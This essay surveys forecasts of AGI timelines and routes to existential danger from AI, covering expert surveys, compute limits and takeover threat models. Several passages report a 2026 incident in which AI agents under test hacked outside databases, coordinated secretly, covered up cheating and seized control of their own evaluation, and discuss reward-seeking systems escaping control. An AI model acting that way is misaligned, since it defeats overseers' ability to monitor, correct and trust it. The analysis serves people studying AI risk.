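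Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that training in advance could be enough to make an AI an existential danger. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so he doubts that current training rules this ability out. The mathematical results of 2026 give him some support, but proving theorems doesn't test whether a system can defeat opponents who adapt to it.

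The economics writer Noah Smith rejects premise 3 more directly. In his newsletter Noahpinion, he argues that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even if progress only continues at its current rate. He thinks the type of AI behind Claude and GPT can probably master robotics too, which would make it much easier to run industry without people. On this view, AI needs no separate breakthrough to become an existential danger, so the two thresholds are close together.

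### AI that automates AI research

An AI that does AI research needs few of the abilities listed in premise 1, because people build, power and repair its data centre and its employers want it to succeed. If it discovered a method for open-ended learning, its successor could have the abilities it lacked. Premise 4 would then be false even if the other three premises were true.

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but agrees that a company that had one would quickly get much stronger AI.

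AI progress might not pause at human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, points out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. But Go has a clear winner and unlimited practice games, and neither is true of inventing technology or winning a war.

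The best defence of premise 4 is that discovering open-ended learning might require open-ended learning. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's doubts about the originality of language models support this defence. But evolution produced human learning by trial and error, without understanding anything. That took hundreds of millions of years, but automated researchers would start with everything people have written about learning and could run experiments much faster. Human researchers could also still supply ideas. Premise 4 therefore looks like the weakest of the four, and this route provides the strongest case that existential danger could come without a human breakthrough. How soon it could happen depends on how much AI speeds up research, and critics such as Naam think the forecasts far exceed what AI does inside companies.

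### Many specialised systems acting together

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, both of the AI Futures Project, argue that many specialised systems acting together could be dangerous even if no single one of them was. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI. The agents might form something like a company, or trade in a market where prices pass on information that no single participant has. Human companies already combine people's skills to build and improve airliners, which no one person knows how to build.

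If groups of AIs can do the same, premise 3 could be true of every system but false of the group. One agent might notice an unfamiliar problem, a second collect data about it, and a third train a specialized model to solve it. The group would have learned something new even though the original agents' weights had not changed.

Whether this works depends partly on how different the agents are. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of solving an unfamiliar problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

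$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If ten copies of one model all fail on the same problems, the probability stays at 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He was concerned about whose values those minds would have. So little variety might make cooperation easier, but it would also leave the group with shared blind spots.

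AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developers didn't intend. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into outside databases, communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating. The incident is evidence that groups of agents can coordinate, but not that they can keep learning without people. This route is plausible but mostly untested, and it overlaps with automated AI research, since a company would probably use a team of specialised agents for it.

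### Human misuse

An AI that helps people do harm doesn't need the abilities in premise 1, because people can supply the goal, the laboratory and the judgment about unfamiliar situations. Someone who wanted to kill everyone also wouldn't need industry to keep running afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the example of an AI that excels at biotechnology research, which could make dangerous pathogens easier to develop whether or not it could also trade stocks or plan a business strategy. Misuse could therefore cause a catastrophe before knowledge-work AGI arrives.

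The case is strong for mass death but much weaker for extinction. In a world of about eight billion people, a pathogen that killed 99.9% would leave eight million alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave eight thousand. In *AI 2027*, the biological weapons don't kill everyone, and drones have to kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. An AI or a group of people could do that only if it still had a working industrial base.

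Nuclear war has a similar limit. According to Breakthrough Journal, a 2025 RAND Corporation study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. RAND thought AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. Breakthrough Journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The objection is fair, and it suggests that causing complete extinction may require the industrial abilities in premise 1 after all.

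Some people who dismiss AI takeover still take biological weapons seriously. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* and compares it to an alien landing. But he lists biological warfare among the real existential risks. If he is right about biological warfare, an AI that made biological weapons much easier to build would increase an existential risk without taking control of anything.

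Cyberattacks are less likely to kill everyone, because survivors can repair a power grid. But they could help a small group seize power, and 80,000 Hours counts unprecedented and lasting human power over other humans among the possible existential outcomes. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might turn against them. AI that could do those jobs would remove that check on their power, and people would still choose the goals. As a route to permanent loss of control, using AI to seize power may be a more serious form of misuse than an attempt to cause extinction.

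### Gradual loss of control

Premise 1 also assumes that humanity resists, but institutions may hand decisions to AI willingly. A bank might let AI decide routine loans and later set its whole lending policy, because the results are good and its competitors are doing the same. Each step could be sensible even if nobody would have agreed to the final result. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that refusing to use AI is also risky when other companies and countries use it. He expects much of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to check other AI.

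Some people suspect that AI companies intend to let this happen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes a debate about "Handoverism", in which critics accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power to AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan. That debate is about superintelligence, however, and it's less clear that institutions would permanently give up control to AI built with current methods.

The weakness described in premise 3 gives people some protection here, because AI that depends on people for correction will eventually perform badly in a crisis unlike its training. That would give people a reason and an opportunity to take decisions back. Whether they could do so would depend on what skills and legal powers they had kept. A government could rehire human loan officers fairly quickly, but it might not be able to regain control of an army of autonomous weapons. Gradually handing decisions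 to AI can probably do serious harm with current methods, but the case that it would lead to *permanent* loss of control is weak unless AI also becomes much better at handling unfamiliar situations.

Giving AI systems crucial roles in the economy could still make other dangers worse. 80,000 Hours argues that systems already in those roles would have a better chance of gaining the resources to disempower people. A successor system produced by automated research would then have less to seize by force.

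### What experts expect

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of AI-driven harm from the ninth survey (Wave 9) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 35% for the median member of the public. Forecasters' most common expectations included cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which needs a new paradigm.

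These figures cover major events, defined as those that cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so they are not forecasts of existential catastrophe. One airliner crash could exceed the death threshold, whereas extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as that threshold requires. The damage threshold is higher, but it equals only about five years of cybercrime losses at the 2025 rate, when the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion.

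The survey also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depend heavily on how capable AI has become by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

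A catastrophe at this threshold could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower. The rapid scenario goes well beyond knowledge-work AGI, since it includes physical tasks, yet the median expert gives only a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. Most experts evidently don't think competence at economic tasks makes mass death likely.

We can't tell from the forecasts whether AI would be able to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires that an AI or a person use that ability and that everyone's defences fail. Some forecasters gave a low probability because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. They could think that AI will reach the existential-risk threshold in the 2030s and still expect humanity to survive the century.

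### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent forecast at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon afterwards, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

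Christiano thinks AI takeover would be about as likely as not if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he expects them to take some precautions, but still calls it exceptionally high. He says he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to base a number on. In the interview with Patel a few days later, he put the chance of takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026).

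His forecast depends mainly on automated AI research. If takeover within a year would require superintelligence, his 10%, taken literally, implies at least a 30% chance that superintelligence arriving so soon would lead to takeover ($0.10 / 0.33 \approx 0.3$). He expects training to produce systems that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them, and he sees the Hugging Face incident as an early version of the danger. The agents there gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation, but he thinks they lacked the ambition to take over completely and a tendency to treat humans as obstacles.

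Gary Marcus had already rejected a similar warning in September from Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is causing real harm but calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports his view that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that there is no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term. This only partly answers Christiano, whose definition of takeover doesn't require extinction.

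Breakthrough Journal objects more specifically to citing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing, put them in a poorly secured test environment and switched off its usual safeguards. The journal argues that the agents then used tactics that training had rewarded, so their behaviour isn't evidence that they had a will of their own. Christiano largely agrees about the cause, and differs from his critics mainly on what would happen if a far more capable model did the same thing.

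Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, identifies this as a crux for many people. He thinks an incident in which an AI took over its own grading could grow until nobody could reverse it, because the AI would have a reason to stop people from regaining control. But he also thinks it could end well, because the AI might get its high score and pursue nothing further, or people might notice in time. The evidence so far makes the early steps credible, but it doesn't make it credible that an AI that can defeat a test environment could go on to defeat a government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

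### If automated research is the only route

Suppose misuse, groups of specialised systems and gradual handover can cause disasters but never an existential catastrophe. The date of existential danger then depends on when AI can automate AI research, how likely it is to find the missing abilities, and how long that takes. If we leave out breakthroughs by people, the relationship is

$$F_X(t + d) = q \times F_R(t)$$

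where $F_R(t)$ is the chance that AI has automated AI research by time $t$, $q$ is the chance that the automated researchers succeed, $d$ is the time they need, and $F_X$ is the chance that existential-risk-level AI has arrived.

For example, a forecaster might be 70% confident that AI will automate AI research by 2030, give the automated research a 60% chance ($q$) of finding what is missing, and expect the search to take two years. The chance of existential-risk-level AI by 2032 is then 42%. It reaches 50% two years after the date by which the forecaster gives automated AI research an 83% chance, which could be much later than 2030. If $q$ is below 50%, the chance of existential-risk-level AI never reaches 50%. A forecaster can therefore expect automated research soon and still have a late median date for existential danger.

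AI research is also knowledge work, so it's hard to combine an early date for knowledge-work AGI with a very late one for existential danger. Someone who expects the first in 2030 and the second in 2045 must think either that AI will do most professional work but remain poor at AI research, or that it will do AI research for many years without developing the abilities that would make it an existential danger. The danger could even come first, since AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research before law or accounting. In that case, slow automation of other office work would be little reassurance that the danger is far off.

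Governments could also widen the gap deliberately. Rodriguez and Cox describe Kokotajlo's "Plan A", a scenario in which countries pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top experts and limit how fast the economy can grow. In this scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, but people haven't built superintelligence, and the pause can continue until they know how to control it. Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time. But if automated research is the only route to existential danger, a pause needs to cover only the few companies with enough computing power to do it, which is easier than preventing misuse by everyone with access to a capable model.

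## Where do dates in the late 2030s and early 2040s come from?

Forecasters arrive at dates in the late 2030s and early 2040s in four main ways. Surveys combine the guesses of many researchers. Some individuals list what today's AI lacks and estimate how long it will take to add. Others expect progress to slow after about 2030, when companies can no longer multiply their computing power every year. And some think AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. The last two views can lead to similar dates, but the chance of reaching AGI in any one year falls after 2030 if it depends mainly on computing power, and may rise if it depends mainly on new ideas.

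### Surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. LEAP's threshold is a version of knowledge-work AGI, since it covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

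| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI becomes as likely as not in about 2057, rather than 2050. This estimate is rough because the median probability and the median date probably come from different experts. But a date in the late 2030s cited from LEAP corresponds to only a one-in-five chance of AGI by then. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

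Superforecasters used to expect AGI much later. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. The tournament's experts gave 45.5% by 2050, close to the LEAP figure, but only 12 to 15 of them answered, and some specialized in nuclear or biological risk.

The 2022 question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and LEAP asks when most of its panel will agree that it does. Either could happen years after the AI arrives, because people already disagree so much about which systems qualify. Another question asked panelists to predict what the panel would say. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* raised a similar problem with it, and the institute revised its report.

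The panel's answers about METR's time horizons suggest another reason for its late dates. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, in line with the slower of METR's trends. But the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only

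$$\log_2(8/3.4) \approx 1.2$$

doublings, so the panel's medians imply that the doubling time will jump from seven months to roughly three years. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown almost immediately, or they answered the questions separately and never compared the results. A slowdown isn't absurd, since agents inside OpenAI have become reliable more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Still, Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached the panel's year-end figure before the survey even closed. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

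An older series of surveys gives earlier dates for a harder threshold. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116. The two forecasts are 10 years apart at the 10% mark (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at the 50% mark.

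A gap this large probably has more to do with how people read the questions than with AI. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, asked only what machines could do, yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations question as also requiring economic deployment. If people who study these surveys read it that way, respondents may have too. 80,000 Hours suggests some may have pictured a world where AI is better at everything but people still work as priests.

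Misreading can't explain every inconsistency. The same researchers gave a 25% chance that machines could do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Every task includes AI research, so the two forecasts are inconsistent. The organisers then have to fit curves to these answers and combine them, and both steps involve judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

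AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2042 figure is the most direct source for a date in the early 2040s, but it was already out of date when it appeared. Respondents gave it before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 existed, and every survey round so far has produced an earlier date than the one before. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues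 AI Impacts used to build its list. These researchers have seen the strongest models, but they also have reasons to be optimistic about their own work.

None of these surveys contains an argument for its date. A respondent may have extrapolated a trend, counted missing abilities or written down a round number, and we can't tell which from the median. We have to look at individuals who explained their reasoning to evaluate it.

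### Lists of things to fix

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. The AI would have to track down receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as quickly and naturally as a person, for any white-collar work.

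The 2032 date is close to a forecast for both knowledge-work AGI and superintelligence. Patel points out that copies of an AI could pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. He thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence even without further algorithmic improvements.

He based both dates on a comparison with the history of language models. He thought AI in 2025 was about as good at using a computer as GPT-2 had been at language, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find one. He also noted that simple ideas can take a long time to get working. Training a model to solve maths and coding problems with checkable answers sounds straightforward, but o1 appeared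 about a year and a half after GPT-4.

These comparisons show that Patel's dates are reasonable, but they would support 2030 or 2036 almost as well. They also have little bearing on his disagreement with people who give earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of the essay but still put a 50% chance on human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then. Ryan Greenblatt objected to Patel's argument but also had a median of about 2032 for "things going crazy".

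Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. He thought agents lacked several things, including continual learning and the ability to use computers well, and that people could fix all of them with enough work. Running Tesla's self-driving programme had made him wary of impressive demonstrations. Getting from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as getting to 90%, and so did each further "nine". If each one takes two years, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs eight more years to reach 99.999%.

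Karpathy called agents "slop" in October, but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He may still think AGI is ten years off, since a programmer can find agents extremely useful without expecting AGI sooner. But his change of opinion weakens the case for a decade, which rested partly on agents taking years to become good.

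In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person and goes on to become superhuman. That means 2030 to 2045, with a midpoint in 2038, or 2035 if we measure by ratios, since 10 years is twice 5 and half of 20. Because he keeps his ideas private, nobody else can judge whether five years is more realistic than twenty. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* objects that the public is being asked to believe superintelligence is within reach when no one has presented a theory of how to build it.

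A list of AI's faults can overstate or understate the work left. One discovery might fix several faults at once, since a system that needed few examples would also learn more easily on the job. But fixing the known faults could reveal others that nobody had noticed, because earlier systems failed before reaching them.

### What happens when growth in computing slows

Patel summed up his view of AGI as "this decade or bust". Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold each year, and he argued that they couldn't keep this up beyond 2030 because they would run short of chips, electricity and money. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply. The world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

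According to 80,000 Hours (2026), AI has grown so fast partly by taking chips, power and skilled staff away from other uses. If this growth continues, by 2032 AI will use such a large share of all three that there will be little more to take. AI companies would then have to wait for the world to build more chip factories and train more engineers. The next large model might also cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors may refuse to fund it unless AI is clearly about to replace human labour on a massive scale.

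A rough calculation gives a similar date. If chips improve by 35% a year, about their long-run rate, companies must roughly triple their spending each year to quadruple their computing ($4/1.35 \approx 3$). If the largest training run costs $10 billion in 2028 and spending grows at that rate, the largest run would cost $1 trillion around 2032.

A slowdown of this kind can turn a date in the early 2030s into one much later. Suppose that companies now use four times as much computing each year and that better algorithms make it go three times as far, a combined increase of twelvefold. After 2030, spending levels off and the easy improvements run out, so the combined figure only doubles each year. If AI would have crossed some threshold in year $t_{\text{old}}$ at the present rate, and that year is after 2030, it now gets there in

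$$t_{\text{new}} = 2030 + \frac{\log 12}{\log 2}\,(t_{\text{old}} - 2030) \approx 2030 + 3.6\,(t_{\text{old}} - 2030)$$

| Date at the present rate | Date if growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 2029 |
| 2032 | 2037 |
| 2034 | 2044 |

So two forecasters who differ by only five years about how hard AGI is can predict dates fifteen years apart. Someone who doesn't know how much computing AGI needs, and thinks each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, would also cut the yearly chance of AGI after 2030 by a factor of 3.6, for example from 9% to 2.5%.

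In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives quartiles of 2027, 2034 and 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The chance of AI reaching this level falls from an average of about 3.6 percentage points a year between 2027 and 2034 to 2.3 between 2034 and 2045. He gives a shortage of computing from about 2028 as one reason for later dates. His median is fairly early, but he leaves a one-in-four chance that AI won't reach this level until after 2045.

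Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who previously worked at Epoch AI, argues for much later dates because of the limits on computing growth. In April 2025 he estimated that remote work would be automated around 2045. He argued that AI had gained abilities such as fluent language and mathematical reasoning only through enormous increases in computing, and that it still lacked several abilities that jobs require, such as carrying out long projects coherently. If each missing ability needs a comparable increase, computing can grow enough before it reaches its limits to provide some of them, but probably not all.

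In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett says that his AGI forecast is the earliest within the group and his colleague Erdil's is the latest. Barnett adds that even his own forecast might not sound bullish to people used to the claims of AI company leaders.

Evidence from 2025 made the case for a slowdown look stronger. Reasoning models had improved very quickly, but 80,000 Hours says that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving them longer to think about each question. The world had enough chips to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to a hundred. Reinforcement learning was also inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, estimates that this makes the training perhaps a millionth as efficient as learning to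 predict text. During 2025, the median AGI forecast on Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

Then progress in 2026 beat most people's expectations. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: larger models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software for agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that all four have kept working so far, and that he underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Agents became much better at long software projects within about a year of Erdil's forecast, which suggests that at least one of the abilities he said AI lacked needed less additional computing than he had thought.

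Fast progress before 2030 makes AI more likely to cross the threshold before the slowdown begins, but it doesn't show that growth can continue after 2030, and it may even use up the spare chips and electricity sooner. 80,000 Hours illustrates how steep the trends have become with Anthropic's revenue, which was growing at an annualised 8,400%. At that rate, it would equal world GDP in 2028, so its growth has to slow within a couple of years.

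A better objection is that whenever one method has given diminishing returns so far, companies have found another to scale. The fundamental unknown, according to 80,000 Hours, is whether they will do so again. The expected slowdown also matters less if AI starts finding better algorithms, as the people who forecast AGI for 2027 or 2028 expect.

Ord remains unconvinced by the shortest timelines. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in capability (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). He still considers such an explosion credible, and he recommends a mix of preparations that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

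### Ideas nobody has had yet

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (July 2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance over the following 45 years or so, with a median of around 2075. By AGI he means something close to existential-risk-level AI. It would figure out how to figure things out, use what it learned to build powerful technology, and so affect the world as much as humanity has, perhaps by killing everyone.

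Benson-Tilsen's yearly probability of AGI rises over time, from about 0.5% to nearly 1%. In 2023 he thought the success of language models was distracting researchers from basic questions about intelligence. He expects some of them to return to those questions once scaling stops producing gains, so he considers AGI more likely in 2037 than in 2027. Patel, by contrast, expects the slowdown around 2030 to make AGI less likely in the years that follow.

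He would model the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several events to happen one after another. If $k$ ideas are missing and each arrives at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year once the previous one is in place, the chance of having them all within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

If each idea takes ten years on average ($\lambda = 0.1$), starting in 2023, the median date for AGI is about 2030 with one idea missing, 2040 with two and 2070 with five. So someone who forecasts AGI around 2040 may just think it is two ideas away. Five missing ideas would give a median close to Benson-Tilsen's, but only about a 1% chance of AGI in the first 12 years. His 3% to 10% is higher because he doesn't know how many ideas are missing and allows for very few. He describes his figures as little more than guesses, and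 the model can't improve on them without estimates of $k$ and $\lambda$.

Benson-Tilsen expects that AGI still needs several missing ideas, and he disputes a common argument for early AGI. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that the computing used for AI is growing much faster than it used to, so it's more likely to reach the amount AGI needs in any given year. Benson-Tilsen replies that this works only if every necessary input is growing. The number of people thinking deeply and originally about intelligence has grown far less than computing has. Adding people also does little to speed up work in which each insight depends on the one before.

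Shulman also argues that with enough computing power, people could run a huge simulation of evolution that would produce intelligence, as natural evolution did. Benson-Tilsen broadly accepts this but doesn't expect it soon. He thinks most simulated worlds would produce nothing interesting, and that the shortcuts needed to make a simulation feasible might remove whatever allowed natural evolution to produce intelligence.

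He is equally doubtful of claims that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play (an AI practising against copies of itself). Self-play made AlphaZero superhuman at chess and Go, but children also invent the games they play. The first working version of an idea is usually much weaker than the version people imagined when they said it would be enough.

One reader found this prior too strong. He thought a clever way to train a model continuously might need little new theory, and that brute force might make up for inefficient learning. He also found it bizarre to expect the remaining ideas to take decades when AI was already speeding up research and attracting enormous attention. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the attention worried him and was one reason his dates weren't even later. But he didn't see why a method that learns mostly what is already in its data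 should keep improving without limit.

He later said that his views had changed little and that his median was definitely after 2035, assuming nobody pauses AI research. The mathematical results of 2026 contradicted one of his forecasts, so he should probably shift his estimate somewhat earlier.

### Definitions explain only part of the disagreement

Since forecasters mean different things by AGI, we might expect those with the hardest definitions to give the latest dates. They often don't:

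| Forecaster | What the AI must do | When they said it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Outperform strong professionals at most non-physical tasks in every occupation | April–May 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Learn any white-collar job as well as a person | June 2025 | 50% by 2032 |
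| Andrej Karpathy | Be AGI, without a list of tasks | October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Learn as well as a person, then become superhuman | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |
| Ege Erdil | Automate remote work | April 2025 | About 2045 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Transform the world through its own discoveries | July 2023 | 50% by about 2075 |
| Abram Demski | Improve itself rapidly and without limit | 2025 | About 50% by 2029 |

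LEAP's experts forecast only knowledge-work AGI, yet they expect it later than Sutskever expects superhuman AI. Their 50% date is after 2045, the latest date he gives. It is also later than the date from the AI Impacts respondents, even though the AI Impacts threshold includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's requirement that most of the panel agree may add a few years, but hardly enough to reverse the order.

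Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's and Demski's forecasts are easier to compare, because the two have discussed the question at length and have similar kinds of AI in mind. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to put about a 50% chance on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, so their medians are more than 45 years apart. Most of this gap comes from their disagreement about originality, which changing the definition of AGI would not settle.

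Demski also says that his estimate depends heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. After talking with Benson-Tilsen, his median estimate is that superintelligence is decades away, and after talking with Kokotajlo, it's a few years. This suggests that the evidence does little to constrain these forecasts, even for someone who knows the arguments well.

Someone who can't decide between two such views might reasonably average them. Suppose one view gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040, nearly all of it before 2032, and the other gives 10%. A forecaster who considers the two views equally plausible then has an overall chance of

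$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

and so a median of 2040, though neither view makes AGI especially likely in or around that year. The average of a divided survey can land on a date for the same reason.

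## Can the arrival of a breakthrough be forecast?

Forecasters can use how often past breakthroughs arrived to estimate a range of dates for the next one, but the range is very wide. Similar formulas give median dates from the late 2020s to the 2050s, depending on which past advances we count. Given the earlier dates, AGI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a breakthrough.

### Why discoveries are hard to date

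Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, if any. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists new paradigms as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of the essay, researchers disagree about whether improving existing designs would fix current models' weaknesses.

A forecaster's date can also change a lot while the list of missing abilities stays the same. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI could be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Between those two forecasts, he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as problems researchers still had to solve. His confidence comes partly from progress with AI agents, but outsiders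 can't tell whether he now thinks fewer ideas are missing or expects people to find them sooner.

People often recognise an idea's importance only years later. In 1934 the physicist Enrico Fermi fired neutrons at uranium and split some of its atoms without realising it. Physicists didn't recognise nuclear fission until late 1938, so a 1936 list of the missing steps towards atomic energy would have included one that had already happened in a laboratory. Similarly, one reader of Astral Codex Ten left an AI doctoral programme in 2016 because he thought deep learning was a fad. The successor to the transformer may already be in a paper that few people have read.

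The philosopher Karl Popper thought that predicting discoveries was impossible in principle. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) explains his reasoning that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. On this view, predicting a discovery in detail would require already having made it. If someone could describe today exactly how a future AI will learn on the job, we would already have the idea. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, whose prediction of mass starvation failed because he couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food.

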